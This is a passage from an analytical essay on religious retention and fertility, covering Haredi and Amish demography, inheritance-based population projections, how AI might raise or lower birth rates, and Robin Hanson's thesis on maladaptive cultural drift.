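Yotzim L'Shinui, an organisation that supports former Haredim, published the latest figures on leaving, which come from Israel's census. By the age of 30, 15.3% of men and 11.9% of women raised Haredi no longer identify as Haredi (Swan, 2026, *More young Israeli Jews are leaving the Charedim than previously thought*). The organisation's previous estimates, from other official data, were 13.5% and 9.6%, so the increase may reflect the change of source more than a rise in the number leaving. Regev and Miletzky, who work at an institute far more sympathetic to the Haredi community, use an exit rate of 13.5%.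 Retention of about 86% therefore seems fairly secure, and is almost the same as the Amish rate.

Regev and Miletzky estimate that 1.5% of young non-Haredi Jews become Haredi. Since young non-Haredi Jews outnumber young Haredim by about three to one, those who join replace about a third of those who leave.

Smaller families may slow Haredi growth much more than departures do. Weinreb (2025), in *Israel 2025*, tracked how many children successive generations of women had at each age. Haredi women aged 25–29 had an average of 2.96 children in 2004 and 2.0 in 2024. Until 2014, women who started later caught up in their thirties, but since then the average has fallen for women in their thirties too. Weinreb projects that Haredi women who reach their early forties by 2034 will have an average of about 5.1 children, and those who reach that age by 2039 about 4.3. The samples are small (the 2024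 figure has a margin of error of ±0.45 children), and he assumes that younger women will have their later children at about the same pace as the generations just ahead of them.

If Haredi women had an average of 6.2 children and 86% of those children stayed Haredi, the next generation would be about 2.7 times as large as its parents' generation. With an average of 4.3 children and the same retention, it would be about 1.8 times as large. If fertility stayed at 6.2, the share leaving would have to rise from 14% to about 40% to slow growth by the same amount.

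Jewish births in Israel rose by 2.6% in the first half of 2026, according to The Algemeiner's *Israeli Jewish Births Surge in 2026, Defying Fertility Slump Across Wealthy World* (2026). This is only weak evidence against Weinreb's projection, because the figure covers all Jewish women and he expects the number of Jewish women in their late twenties to grow by about 14% by 2030. Births can therefore rise even if each woman has fewer children.

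High fertility can eventually affect elections as well. Cahaner and Malach report that the two main Haredi parties, Shas and United Torah Judaism, won 8.2% of the vote in 1992 and 14.1% in 2022. But more than half of Haredim are under 20, so they make up well under 14% of Israeli adults. Either Haredim voted at much higher rates than other Israelis in 2022, or many of the parties' votes came from people who are not Haredi.

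### Religious and secular families in rich countries

Outside such strict communities, religious people also have more children than secular people, although the difference is usually smaller. In Israel, secular and traditional Jewish women have between 1.9 and 2.2 children and religious women who are not Haredi have 3.74, according to Ynet's *For first time since Israel’s founding, population growth falls below 1%*. Weinreb projects that these figures will fall to about 1.7 and 2.3 within about 15 years. The gap would then shrink from more than one and a half children to a little over half a child.

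Peri-Rotem (2016), in *Religion and Fertility in Western Europe*, found that across successive generations of women, the fertility gap between the more and less religious held steady or widened in France and the Netherlands, but seems to have narrowed in Britain. Research from Spain suggests how such a gap can widen as religion declines. Between 1985 and 1999, fertility fell among non-practising Catholic women but not among practising ones. As casual believers stop attending services, those who remain are more committed, and may be people who already wanted large families.

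The devout can become a smaller share of the population even as their fertility advantage grows, if enough of them stop practicing. More than 70% of Dutch Catholics went to church regularly in 1970, but fewer than a quarter did by the end of the century, a decline too fast for any realistic advantage in births to offset.

It is harder to tell whether secularisation has slowed since. Pew Research Center reports that the share of the world's population with a religion fell by about one percentage point between 2010 and 2020, to about 76%, but two measurements give only an average rate and can't show whether that rate changed. Peri-Rotem notes that churchgoing among French Catholics had settled at a low rate by the time of her study, which is some evidence that decline can level off, perhaps because most people likely to stop attending had already stopped. Religion could still decline a lot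 in countries with many half-committed believers.

### What keeps children in a religion

Parents who visibly practise their religion seem to pass it on better than parents who only profess it. One explanation is that children have good reason to be wary of what adults tell them, and regular practice is evidence of sincerity. Going to services every week would be a waste of time for someone who did not believe. Researchers call such behaviour a credibility-enhancing display.

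Ishii and Watanabe tested this idea in *Cultural transmission and religious belief* (2024), using survey data from 43 countries or regions. Among 8,900 people born between 1971 and 1981, having a mother who attended services weekly multiplied the odds of believing in God by 1.81, and having a father who did multiplied them by 2.89. If half of the people with neither parent attending weekly believe, these ratios imply that belief rises to about 64% when only the mother attended weekly and 74% when only the father did.

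Among people born between 1981 and 1990, the ratios were almost exactly reversed, at 2.94 for mothers and 1.83 for fathers, so these results don't show that fathers matter more. Having two observant parents multiplied the odds by a little over five in both generations.

Other adults matter too. People were more likely to believe if more of the older generation in their country took part in religious activities every week. Among those born between 1971 and 1981, a father's attendance multiplied the odds of belief by about 4.2 in countries where few older adults took part, but by 2.0 where more did. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's model predicts a pattern like this, because what parents teach matters most when few other people share their trait. But Ishii and Watanabe found no such interaction for belief in God among people born in the 1980s.

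The study is limited evidence about retention. It measures belief in God, and people can stay in a religion without believing or believe after leaving. It also relies on adults' memories of their parents, and devout adults may remember their parents as more devout than they were. Observant parents may also differ from less observant ones in other ways, including the genes they pass on.

Economic development predicts switching too, but there are many exceptions. Switching is rare in many Muslim-majority countries at various levels of development, and in Thailand and Cambodia, which are mostly Buddhist. Law may be part of the reason. Pew Research Center notes that Algeria, Brunei, Egypt and Malaysia penalise people who leave Islam for another religion. People who could face punishment may not tell an interviewer that they have left, so the 99% retention rate for Muslims could somewhat overstate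 private belief.

Isolation from outsiders is another plausible cause of retention, but the Haredi evidence for it is weak. According to Cahaner and Malach, the share of Haredi adults who use the internet rose from 28% in 2008–09 to 69% in 2024. If isolation were essential, one might expect many more people to be leaving by now. But a 2018 estimate cited by Weinreb put net losses at 15%, about the same as the latest exit rate. The two estimates use different methods, though, and many Haredim who grew up with the internet are not yet 30, so more of them may still leave. In an American survey, three-quarters of people aged 65 or over who had left their childhood religion had done so by 30.

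Men often enlist in Israel's army after leaving Haredi society, so their service can't have caused them to leave. The Jerusalem Post reports surveys of 663 former servicemen from Haredi backgrounds, most of whom had left the community before they enlisted. About 60% of men who leave Haredi society go on to enlist. Even so, a common argument in Israel's conscription debate is that army service makes Haredi men less religious.

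### When values change and the label stays

Membership is a poor measure of values when people keep a religious identity but change how they live. Weinreb found that Muslim women's fertility in Israel fell from 3.29 children per woman in 2016 to 2.71 in 2025. Sapir's *Faith and Fertility in Israel* reports that women in Tunisia now have almost as few children as women in France, and that fertility in Yemen has fallen by more than half in 30 years. Islam can therefore keep nearly all its members while losing part of the birth advantage that has made it grow.

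European Christians are an older example. At the time of Peri-Rotem's study, more than half of people in Britain called themselves Christian, but only about a fifth of the population attended services at least once a month. She cites the sociologist David Voas, who calls this kind of attachment "fuzzy fidelity". Some people identify as Christian because their parents had them baptised, or because they associate Christianity with their nation. Many Catholics reject their church's teaching on sexuality, especially contraception, which helps explain why Catholic families in several countries became about as small as other families. Attendance predicts family size better than affiliation does, so it is probably the better proxy for values about family life.

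Behaviour is also an imperfect guide to values. Just over half of Haredi women had jobs in 2002, and 81% do now. The share of Haredi primary pupils in state-supervised Haredi schools rose from 0.6% in 2014 to 7.8% in 2026. Either change could reflect weaker commitment, but Regev and Miletzky attribute the growth of these schools mainly to economic pressure, since the state track offers schools steadier funding and spares parents high fees. A family under financial strain may change its behaviour long before its beliefs, if its beliefs change at all.

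People can also give up a label and keep most of the values. About two-thirds of those who leave Haredi society still identify as religious or traditional-religious, according to earlier research by Yotzim L'Shinui that Swan reports. A Times of Israel headline describes leaving as *'Not an issue of faith, but rather of lifestyle'*. The evidence on leavers' lives is thin, and Yotzim L'Shinui's in-depth 2021 survey covered only 271 people, according to The Jewish Press (2021). About 14 of every 100 children raised Haredi leave the community, so if the two-thirds figure is roughly right, only about five of the 100 stop identifying as religious or traditional-religious.

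## Will high-fertility groups take over in the long run?

At their present rates of birth and retention, the Amish and the Haredim would eventually outnumber everyone around them. Some researchers argue that low fertility must be temporary everywhere, because people who have many children in modern conditions pass that tendency on. Critics answer that children often don't follow their parents, and that birth rates are falling even in groups with large families. If the critics are right, high-fertility groups could still come to dominate the population, but both they and the population as a whole would be shrinking.

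### Adding inheritance to the UN's projections

For most of history, a strong sex drive was enough to produce children. Contraception changed that, as Robert VerBruggen explains in the Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?* Selection now presumably favours people who consciously want children and who have more than one or two even when they could be doing more enjoyable things. Other traits can spread if people who have them also have larger families. PsyPost's *Left-leaning Americans are driving the U.S. birth decline, new study finds* reports that Martin Fieder and Susanne Huber have studied whether political leanings spread this way, since parents tend to pass them on and family size differs between left and right.

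Collins and Page (2019), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, put this argument into the United Nations' own population model. In the UN's model, a country's fertility falls below 2.1 children per woman and then fluctuates around a long-term average, μ. If f is fertility now and ρ is the share of any deviation that remains after five years, fertility five years later is

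f′ = μ + ρ(f − μ) + a random error.

Collins and Page replaced this with the breeder's equation, which predicts how much a trait changes in one generation:

R = h²S.

R is the change. S, the selection differential, is the gap between the average family size among all women and the average among mothers when each mother is counted once per child. A mother of six is therefore counted six times, and a childless woman is not counted. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation between people that comes from their genes. Studies of twins and families in low-fertility countries mostly put the heritability of family size between 0.2 and 0.4, and Collins and Page used 0.3.

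They also assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If women have f children on average, the average child then grows up in a family of f + 1, so S is always one child. Fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per generation, or 0.05 every five years. A country that starts at 1.6 children per woman reaches 2.4 after 80 years.

| Median projection for the end of the century | Without inheritance | With inheritance |
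|---|---|---|
| World fertility | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| European fertility | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North American fertility | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |
| European population | 660 million | 800 million |
| North American population | 500 million | 650 million |

Collins and Page put the chance that the world's population stops growing this century at less than 5%.

The fixed selection differential is a serious weakness. It makes fertility in rich countries rise at the same speed however low it is, and only random error in the model can lower it. World fertility has also fallen faster than Collins and Page projected. Their projection falls from 2.52 in 2010–15 to 2.21 at the end of the century, but actual fertility had already reached about 2.25 by 2023, according to the Economics Observatory. Collins and Page say that new lifestyles or technologies could delay the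 recovery, and that their simulations assume none appear.

### How strongly family size runs in families

In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, Robin Hanson questions why selection would start to reverse the fall in fertility now, when it did not visibly do so during the long declines of the Greek and Roman empires or the last few centuries of falling birth rates. One of the two researchers behind the 2019 projections replied in the comments that anyone who expects a long decline has to explain how culture can keep cancelling the effect of selection, which accumulates every generation.

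*Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition* (Vogl, 2020) partly answers Hanson on the modern fertility decline. It uses surveys from 40 developing countries to compare how many children women had by age 25 with how many siblings they had. Among Bolivian women born in 1945–54, the two were unrelated. Among those born in 1975–83, each extra sibling was associated with 0.08 more children. The link also strengthened over time across the 40 countries, though it was usually weaker than in Bolivia. In some older cohorts, women from large families had fewer children than other women.

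Vogl attributes this pattern to education. Before fertility starts to fall, better-educated parents have more children because they can afford them. When it starts to fall, educated people are the first to choose small families. A girl born into a large, prosperous family just before the change therefore gets more schooling than average and later has fewer children than average. A generation later, large families are mostly less educated, so their daughters get less schooling and have more children, which restores the positive link between a woman's number of siblings and her number of children. Vogl expects that the link was also positive before fertility began to fall, but his surveys do not go back far enough to show it.

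So selection could do little to resist the decline when it began. It resists now, but weakly. In countries where fertility has fallen below three children per woman, Vogl estimates that the extra daughters from large families raise the fertility rate by about 4%. At a rate of 2.5, that is 0.1 children per generation, a third of what Collins and Page add, even though Vogl's estimate includes cultural inheritance as well as genetic. The link between generations tends to be stronger in rich countries, so the effect may be larger there. But it need not keep strengthening. In France it halved between women born in the late 1920s and women born in the 1960s, even allowing for differences in social background, according to *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?*

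### When most daughters follow their mothers and the population still shrinks

*Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, 2022) shows that a population can shrink even if one group in it has large families and most of that group's children have large families too. The paper uses a Markov model, in which a daughter's chances of having a large family depend only on which group her mother belonged to. The model resembles the earlier two-group model, except that people can move between the groups in both directions.

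The model counts only women. High-fertility women have a daughters each (more than one), and low-fertility women have b (fewer than one). A daughter of a high-fertility mother takes after her with probability r, and a daughter of a low-fertility mother does so with probability s. If there are H and L women of the two types now, the next generation has

H′ = raH + (1 − s)bL

L′ = (1 − r)aH + sbL.

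If nobody joins the high-fertility type (s = 1), this is the earlier two-group model, and the whole population shrinks in the long run whenever ra is below 1. If some daughters do join, the high-fertility type needs slightly lower retention to survive, and the population shrinks if

ra < [1 − ab + b(a − 1)s] / (1 − b).

In Arenberg and colleagues' example, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each, 80% of whom stay in that group, while low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters each, 75% of whom stay in theirs. The population shrinks because ra is 0.96, below the threshold of about 0.975. The table follows 100 women of each type.

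| Generation | High-fertility women | Low-fertility women | Total | High-fertility share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 1 | 104 | 49 | 153 | 68% |
| 2 | 104 | 37 | 141 | 74% |
| 3 | 103 | 34 | 137 | 75% |
| 10 | 94 | 30 | 124 | 75% |

The high-fertility type makes up three-quarters of the population within three generations, then shrinks along with everyone else by about 1.3% per generation. A researcher who surveyed these women would find that family size runs strongly in families and might wrongly conclude that the population would grow.

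The example is close to the boundary, since retention of a little over 81% would have stopped the decline. Strict groups in the real world are far from it. For the Amish, ra is about 2.6, so departures alone will not stop their growth, and retention may be improving. A comment on *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* cites Henry Harpending and Gregory Cochran on this point. They argue that each generation of leavers removes the people least suited to Amish life, and that the share leaving used to be 18–24%.

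### Falling fertility in high-fertility groups

The other half of the reply from Arenberg and colleagues concerns falling fertility, which is a bigger threat to the growth of groups like the Amish. They looked at the average number of children women had by age 30 in 48 mostly developing countries, which account for about 60% of the world's births. That number fell in all but two of the countries between women born in the early 1950s and those born in the late 1980s. Later childbearing could explain some of the decline, but it also appears at older ages. They also divided women in India into 16 groups by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a city, and found that fertility fell in every group.

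Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but completed family size fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. *Understanding Latin America's Fertility Decline* (Onofri, Berniell and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that Latin American birth rates fell after 2000 mainly because women within each age and education group had fewer children. Younger and less-educated women contributed most to the fall.

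These are broad categories, and none is a closed community with its own schools and marriage market. The Haredim are a better test. Their fertility fell from 7.3 to 6.2 children per woman between 2003 and 2023. With 86% of children raised Haredi staying in the community, it would stop growing through births at about 2.4 children per woman. If fertility kept falling at the same rate, it would reach that level in roughly 70 years, and by then the Haredim would be a far larger part of Israel's population than they are now.

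Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, find that where the number of children women have over their lifetimes has fallen low, it has not rebounded. They conclude that persistently low fertility is a likely future. However, the record is too short to rule out a slow recovery. An upward push of 0.1 children per generation would be hard to detect during a much larger decline driven by culture.

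### New reasons to have fewer children

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, explain how culture could keep cancelling the effect of selection. Colleran's review, *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (2016), describes their two models, which separate the lifestyle people would prefer from the one they lead. At the start, 80% of people would prefer a low-fertility lifestyle but cannot adopt it until they see it. Once it appears, it spreads quickly and fertility drops. The other 20% keep having large families, and if their children reliably inherit that preference, high fertility eventually returns.

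In the second model, children can differ from their parents, and people have several preferences that affect family size, so new lifestyles can keep attracting the descendants of people who resisted the old ones. Someone with no interest in a demanding career might still decide against having a third child to be able to travel. Kolk and colleagues found that low fertility can persist if new lifestyles keep appearing quickly.

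Collins and Page doubt that new lifestyles will have so much effect. People in rich countries already have reliable contraception, and women already work almost as much as men, yet the families that are growing have kept having children. To hold fertility down, a new lifestyle would have to appeal to people in a way that existing ones do not. This argument is reasonable for careers and contraception, but weaker for inventions that have no precedent.

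The most optimistic recent model, from Galiani and Sosa's *Composition Beats Collapse* (2025), builds on Bisin and Verdier's model, in which parents work harder to pass on their values when few others share them. When the newer model is fitted to American and global data, groups with high fertility and high retention gain share until the total population grows again. In the global simulation, Islam becomes the largest religious tradition over ten generations.

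Whether the population returns to growth depends heavily on the inputs. When Galiani and Sosa divide Americans by religion, the population grows, but when they divide them by race, it shrinks. The religious version uses the family sizes of women who have finished having children, while the racial version uses birth rates from 2023, after a long decline. Both versions describe the same country, so they cannot both be right about its total population. Groups with larger families gain share in both versions, which makes that result more believable.

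A group can also gain population share much more easily than it can grow. Suppose 10% of a population averages 1.9 children per woman, everyone else averages 1.3, and no one switches groups. The higher-fertility group becomes the majority after six generations, but by then it has shrunk to 55% of its original size.

### Generations and the pace of AI

These models measure time in generations of about 30 years, while AI companies release new systems every few months. A girl born in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, will turn 30 in 2052. The table shows how much births could change the population over different periods. It assumes that the Amish population keeps growing at its 2017–2026 rate, the Haredi population grows by 3.45% a year, and the rest of Israel's population grows by 1% a year.

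| Years from now | Fertility gain in Collins and Page's model | Amish population | Haredi share of Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 children per woman | 0.57 million | 16% |
| 30 | 0.3 | 1.1 million | 23% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 9.4 million | 62% |

Falling Haredi fertility already makes the extrapolation in the last row doubtful. If transformative AI arrives within 30 years, the Amish will still be a tiny share of the US population when it does. Israel is an exception, because the Haredim are already a large minority there and could have considerably more political weight within a decade or two. Large religions can also gain or lose a few percentage points of the world's population in that time.

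A takeover that needs two centuries depends on how AI affects births and retention during almost all of that period. Collins and Page list robotics, artificial intelligence, new reproductive medicine and very attractive virtual reality among the things that could upset their projections.

### Could AI raise or lower fertility?

Any answer is mostly conjecture, because the evidence comes from societies in which adults work for a living and women carry pregnancies.

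Income without work might raise fertility. In the economic model Vogl uses, raising children takes both time and money. When wages are higher, parents lose more income by spending time on children, and a high return on schooling encourages them to have fewer children and educate them better. If AI did nearly all work, parents would lose little income by spending time on children, and schooling might no longer raise earnings, so the model would favor larger families. Careers are also a source of status. Colleran describes an argument by Richerson and Boyd that people may have fewer children in order to compete for prestigious positions, where others notice and copy them. Without jobs, that competition might fade, or it might move to something else that takes just as much time.

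The evidence on how money affects fertility weighs against this idea. Kearney and Levine, in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* (2025), conclude that short-term changes in income or prices cannot explain the widespread decline in fertility. They attribute it to "shifting priorities", with parenthood taking a smaller place in adult life. Geruso and Spears add that policies meant to encourage births can greatly change the number of babies born in a given year without much changing how many children women have over their lives. A basic income might likewise bring births forward without adding many. But neither finding comes from a society where most people had stopped working, so a basic income could still have a large effect in one.

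AI could lower fertility by giving people more appealing things to do. The Institute for Family Studies' *Cohort changes in fertility patterns and the role of shifting priorities* (2026) uses data on six rich countries to argue that fertility depends partly on which lifestyles and forms of consumption a society accepts. AI companions and personalised entertainment might be the kind of new lifestyle that Kolk and colleagues had in mind, and AI could also speed up the invention of others. These lifestyles seem to threaten birth rates more directly than unemployment does. They would also widen the fertility gap between most people and any sect that refused the technology, so average fertility could fall while selection for high fertility became stronger.

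Longer lives would slow any takeover, even if people had the same number of children. If each generation is 0.8 times the size of the one before, a population normally shrinks. If nobody died, it would grow towards five times the size of its first generation, because 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² and so on adds up to 5. A group whose generations keep getting larger would still overtake it eventually, but would have to outnumber all its generations combined. If women could safely have children at 60, they might have more children or start having them later.

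Artificial wombs would remove the burden of pregnancy but leave about 18 years of parenting, so they might make little difference to couples with other priorities. They could matter more to governments. Willy and Faria (2025), in *Techno-natalism*, report that more countries are promoting reproductive technologies such as IVF to raise birth rates. Marois and Lutz (2026) instead recommend that governments adapt to low birth rates by changing pension systems and investing in education, according to IIASA, an international research institute in Austria.

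If machines could also raise children, a state or a wealthy sect could have as many as it could pay for, and its growth would no longer depend on how many women wanted large families. Nobody knows whether children raised that way would keep the values of the state or sect that paid for them.

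## Has modern culture stopped adapting?

Robin Hanson sees falling fertility as one symptom of a larger problem. He thinks modern norms no longer match what a population needs to sustain itself, because the process that used to correct them has broken down. He set out the argument in an April 2024 essay, according to *My Culture Posts*, and was still posting new instalments on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, in October 2026.

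The argument starts from how people copy one another. As Hanson explains in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, someone who wants to catch more fish can see who catches the most for the least effort and copy how they fish. A norm about when to marry is much harder to judge this way, because its results take decades to appear and have many other causes. People therefore tend to copy nearly everything about those who seem successful, including habits that did not contribute to their success.

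Conformity makes such norms even harder to test. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interview with the podcaster Ivan, Hanson gave the example of organ donation (presumably paid donation), which he said only Iran allows. People elsewhere can't try it on their own, so it will spread only if Iran does so well that other countries copy it. Hanson argues that norms like this improve through competition between whole cultures. That requires many cultures with different norms, with some cultures growing and others disappearing.

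Hanson pictures each culture as a point in a space of possible ways of life. Cultures inside the adaptive region of this space grow and split, while those outside it shrink and die. The region moves as technology and circumstances change, and cultures drift too. Some cultures will stay inside the region if there are many of them, if they and the region move slowly, and if cultures outside it disappear fast enough for others to take their place. Hanson thinks these conditions held in 1700 and have all worsened since.

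| Condition | Around 1700 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cultures | Hundreds of thousands, mostly peasant communities of about a thousand people | One global elite culture, or perhaps ten cultures on a generous count |
| Selection between cultures | Famine, war and disease often finished off a culture that went wrong | Mainly differences in fertility, which take centuries to have much effect |
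| Change in surroundings | World population doubled in about a thousand years | The world economy doubles in under 20 years |
| Change from within | Too slow for one generation to notice | Fast, with youth movements and activists pushing for it |

He thinks technology and business practices still improve quickly, because people can try new ones without anyone's permission. But he thinks the norms that everyone has to share are getting worse. Besides low fertility, *Our Big Oops* lists rising mental illness and drug addiction, too much regulation, and overspending on education and medicine as likely symptoms.

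If current trends continue, Hanson expects the world's population and economy to peak and decline, innovation to stop, and tolerance to fade. Meanwhile, insular groups such as the Amish and the Haredim would grow until their values dominated. His precedent is Christianity, which he says doubled every 20 years for three centuries in the Roman Empire, growing about 33,000-fold. But once the new majority was rich and at peace, it would form a global culture with its own activists, and its values would drift too. If Hanson is right, no value system will stay dominant until people find another way to keep norms adaptive.

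### Are cultures like species?

Hanson supports his claim about whole cultures with an analogy from biology. Members of a species must share certain features to breed, so those features can't vary much within the species. They change mainly when some species multiply and others die out. A big species is better at improving the features that can vary among its members, but many small species together have more versions of the shared features. Coral reefs, rivers and rainforests divide life into many small species, and Hanson told Ivan that more of today's life descends from species in these fragmented habitats than from species in large, open ones. He concludes that selection between species has mattered more than selection within them. When Ivan asked how much more, Hanson called the difference substantial but said he would have to check the papers.

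This inference is weak even in biology. Isolated populations split into new species more often, so a reef could leave many descendant species even if none of them outcompeted other species. Isolation can also leave a species poorly prepared to compete. Many island species, including the dodo, died out after people and animals arrived from the continents.

Firms are a better comparison, because they consist of people and researchers have data on many of them. An employee can't ignore company-wide rules about documentation, so better rules spread mainly when firms that have them do well. Hanson says that industries with many small firms innovate more than industries with a few large ones. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he adds that most innovation in an industry comes from good companies replacing bad ones. He argues that corporate cultures usually decay, even though managers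 can fire people and stand to make a fortune by preventing it. The host, Jim Rutt, led two corporate turnarounds, and in one only 10 of the original 110 employees remained after a year. He guessed that about a third of turnarounds succeed. National leaders have less power over a much larger culture, so their chances of turning it around look worse.

Cultural decay is not inevitable. Brahm and Poblete (2024) built a formal model in which members of an organisation choose between innovating and following tradition. Leaders influence that choice by shaping members' beliefs and their willingness to help one another, and the right culture helps the organisation adapt when its surroundings change. The model doesn't estimate how often real leaders create such a culture.

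The analogy between cultures and species is weakest at the borders between cultures, because cultures borrow from one another all the time, while animals of different species rarely exchange genes. Ivan pointed out that the finance departments of two companies may have more in common with each other than with their own companies' engineers. Hanson replied that each behaviour varies at its own scale, such as a family, a firm, a nation or the whole world, and that he worries most about behaviour that varies only at very large scales. This is a good answer, but it means giving up the idea that a culture is a unit like a species. There is then no single number of cultures to count, so Hanson would have to show the loss of variety separately for each norm.

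Borrowing also lets a norm die out while the people who held it, and most of their culture, carry on. A country can drop a bad law and copy a neighbour's within a few years, far faster than the neighbour could replace its population. But it is hard to work out what to copy. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, which Ivan wrote after the interview, suggests that by 1870 other nations were copying whatever the successful British did, which is why people around the world now wear suits, play golf and grow lawns.

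The essay *What is cultural evolution like?*, by a behavioural scientist who has worked with evolutionary theories of culture on and off for over 20 years, calls their appeal elegant but brittle. Hanson's species analogy fits that description because it explains well why some norms are hard to improve from within, but can't establish how much competition between cultures those norms need.

### How many cultures are enough?

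A huge fall in the number of cultures might matter a great deal or hardly at all. Suppose that a fraction x of possible norms would suit some new circumstance, and that each of N cultures picks a norm at random, independently of the others. The chance that at least one culture has a suitable norm is

1 − (1 − x)ᴺ.

| Norms that would work | 100,000 cultures | 200 cultures | 10 cultures | 1 culture |
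|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 65% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | nearly 100% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

If one norm in ten would work, 200 nations are about as likely to include a workable one as 100,000 villages. But if only one in 10,000 would, the villages almost certainly include one, and merging them into nations nearly always loses it. This calculation overstates the villages' chances, because neighbours copied one another and their norms were not independent. The main uncertainty, though, is how rare workable norms are, which Hanson does not estimate.

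Norms that sustain fertility can't be very rare, because the Amish and the Haredim already have norms that make their populations grow. The world still has the variety it needs to reverse a decline in population, and Hanson's own forecast relies on this. But he can't find a group that combines large families with advanced technology, let alone with the open inquiry he values most. He therefore worries less that culture has run out of adaptive options than that the remaining ones leave out much of what he likes about the modern world.

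### What has anyone measured?

Faster economic growth is the best measured of the four changes since 1700. Hanson assumes that norms have to change about as fast as the economy does, which is much less certain than the growth figures. A world economy that doubles in 20 years does not necessarily need new norms every 20 years, because some norms, such as keeping promises, are as useful to programmers as they were to peasants.

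Claims about how much cultures vary are mostly estimates. When Ivan asked whether an index could track cultural variety, Hanson said the hard part was deciding how to weight each kind of difference. He counts only differences that affect which groups survive and reproduce, not food, clothes or holidays. His evidence for a global elite culture is largely that the ambitious young people he meets from everywhere seem alike. As a professor, he probably meets the most international people from any country, so this is weak evidence about everyone else. Surveys of values in many countries are a better test of whether values are converging, but none go back to 1700.

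Hanson is surely right that famine and epidemics threaten fewer communities than they once did, but selection between cultures may not have been weak throughout the modern period. In his account, governments turned hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures into one or two hundred national ones by imposing common languages, measures and markets, partly because integrated markets made governments richer and paid for bigger armies. This intense selection removed the variety that later selection would have needed, and it favoured whatever made states powerful at the time, which may not suit a rich and peaceful world.

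The claim that culture changes faster from within has the least support. Hanson says that in surveys he has run, the young won at least three-quarters of their conflicts with the old, but people may mostly remember the conflicts that changed something. Fast change also need not be harmful. Hanson thinks these changes are harmful on the whole because activists and youth movements don't choose their causes by asking what will help a society last.

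That leaves fertility, which researchers have measured well but can explain in several ways. A reader commenting on *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* argues that birth rates fell mainly for economic reasons: women could earn more, children became less economically valuable to their parents, and fewer children died. The reader adds that Japan did not cut its birth rate just to copy the West. Hanson blames shared norms, such as starting a family later and giving each child a lot of attention. Kearney and Levine conclude that parenthood has become a lower priority for people, which supports Hanson's view, though economic change may be partly why.

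Fertility fell in nearly every country that Arenberg and colleagues studied. If separate cultures were changing at random, some should have moved towards larger families, so something common to nearly all of these countries must be responsible. It could be a global culture, a global economy, or the return to human nature that Hanson includes in his broad sense of drift. Which of these it is can't be determined from fertility figures alone.

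### Adaptive by what measure?

An organism is well adapted if it tends to leave descendants. The meaning of "adaptive" is less clear for a culture, because a norm such as a preference for small families can spread through cultural selection even when natural selection disfavors it.

Hanson returns to his argument that survival comes before any other goal. He accepts that people still select behaviour by copying elites, but thinks the markers of status they go by have drifted. The survival argument is a fair defence of using population as the measure, but it fits some of his other symptoms badly, because heavy regulation and wasteful medical spending may be bad without making a population less likely to survive.

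It also doesn't settle whether a culture can sustain itself through converts. Ivan noted that most of his friends in San Francisco and New York have small families but come from large ones, and that European cities lasted for centuries although deaths in them outnumbered births. Perhaps fertile communities could supply a less fertile civilisation with people indefinitely. Hanson answered that leavers join the dominant culture because it is large and attractive. Once it has declined, people who leave a strict sect may instead form a less strict one nearby, with no particular interest in science or technology.

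In the two-group model, with 85% retention and a high-fertility group that starts at 0.1% of the population, the low-fertility group shrinks to about a quarter of its starting size by the seventh generation. After that, it gains more people from the other group than it loses through low fertility, and by the eleventh generation it is larger than it was at the start. A quarter of today's world population is about two billion people, roughly as many as were alive in the late 1920s, when the world had plenty of large cities and universities. Its smaller size alone would not stop such a culture from attracting converts, so Hanson's side of the disagreement depends on the further claim that it would stagnate.

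Hanson bases that claim on economic models in which innovation is roughly proportional to economic activity, so a shrinking economy adds less and less to existing knowledge. Ivan calls this the weakest part of the argument. His *Considerations on Cultural Drift* points out that Charles Jones, the economist whose model Hanson cites, says his results "are not a forecast". It also quotes Robert Boyd, who thinks that specialised institutions have made innovation less dependent on population and that ten billion people is a lot. Hanson suspects that Boyd doesn't know the relevant economics. He accepts that machines could replace the missing people if human-level AI became cheap soon enough, but doubts that this will happen within the next 50 to 100 years. Ivan found this pessimistic, and it looks more so now. Even if AI kept the economy growing, that would not stop norms from drifting.

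### Can people correct norms on purpose?

Vaccines and better crops now solve problems that once wiped out whole communities, and nobody had to wait for a culture with better habits to take over. Governments might be able to correct harmful norms in a similar way. Hanson doubts this because he thinks humans evolved to copy one another before they could reason much. In his account, people came to use reason for choices they could judge well but kept copying norms, which are hard to judge, and they often use reason only to justify what they have already decided.

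Even if this history is right, it shows only that reasoning about norms is difficult. Hanson does it when he argues that norms have gone wrong. Slow feedback seems a more serious obstacle, since a government that tries to raise fertility must wait decades to learn how many children women have. Politics is also an obstacle. Ivan considers several ways to restore cultural variety and finds an objection to each. Children from small experimental communities tend to join the mainstream unless the communities are very insular, and most people hate insular communities enough to call them cults. National laws leave little room for local experiments with marriage or parenting, and most government attempts to redesign a culture have failed, some with terrifying results.

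More variety would also have drawbacks. Hanson accepts that splitting the world into insular groups would slow innovation, and Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues, in *Paradox of Diversity in the Collective Brain*, treat diversity as both a help and a hindrance to innovation. In October 2026, Hanson wrote about deliberate trials of culture and warned that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find ways to adapt other than "mass death and fragmentation". So he thinks norms could improve without cultures dying, but that nobody has yet made an alternative work.

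### Would adaptive values be better?

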